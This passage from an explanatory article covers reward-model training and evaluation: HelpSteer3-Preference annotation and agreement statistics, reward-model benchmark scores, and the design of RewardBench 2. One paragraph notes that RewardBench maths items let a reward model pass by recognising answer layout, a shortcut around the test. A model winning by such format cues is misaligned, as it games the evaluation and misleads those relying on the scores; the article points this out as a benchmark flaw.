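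They also trained a Bradley-Terry model and a regression model separately and combined their scores. In best-of-n sampling, this combination did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone, because the regression model was weak. A jointly trained model did better than both, and its comparison score alone did about as well as the average of its two outputs. The ratings therefore seem to have improved the hidden state that both outputs share.

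A developer who wants absolute scores needs the attribute output alone, because it is the only output with a training target that fixes its scale. Averaging it with the comparison score reintroduces an unknown offset for each prompt.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

For NVIDIA's next preference dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on the same scale from -3 to 3 and briefly justified their choice. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, more than four times as many as its predecessor. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries or regions took part, including software engineers for code and people with relevant degrees for science.

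Kappa was 0.890 after filtering, compared with the 0.878 listed for HelpSteer2-Preference. The older figure excludes pairs with no overall preference, while the new one appears to include them. If it does, the fair comparison is with 0.843, the older figure with those pairs included, and the improvement is 0.047 rather than 0.012.

The strength of recorded preferences can depend on who collects them. Scale AI managed the general, science and code sets, where preferences cluster around -2 and 2. A firm called Translated managed the multilingual set, where they cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

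This difference in spread also affects kappa, which was 0.896 for the general set and 0.857 for the multilingual one. Together with the published standard deviations of 2.04 and 1.70, these kappas imply that the mean squared difference between annotators was about 0.87 for the general set and 0.83 for the multilingual one. The multilingual annotators disagreed no more than the others, and their kappa was lower because they used less of the scale.

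Wang and colleagues trained reward models on these comparisons, starting from Llama 3.3 70B and leaving out ties. Their best model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, a test for language-model judges. Both scores were about 10 points above those of earlier reward models. Models that write an assessment before giving a verdict did even better.

They no longer used RewardBench, where the top models exceed 95%. The benchmark also relies on GPT-4 for some answers. In its maths tasks, the correct solutions put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the incorrect ones put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can pass by recognising the layout.

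*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original RewardBench's prompts with new ones written by people. It has 1,865 cases on factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. Outside the ties set, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and Malik and colleagues report that its scores correlate highly with how useful a reward model is in practice.

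The new format explains part of the drop. A model that scores the correct response above any single wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

Some tasks, including the robot videos, still use absolute scores, but much current work needs only a choice among responses. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests written guidance for language-model judges. For each RewardBench 2 prompt, the judge sees all four responses together and names the best. The researchers left out the ties set because it did not fit this procedure.
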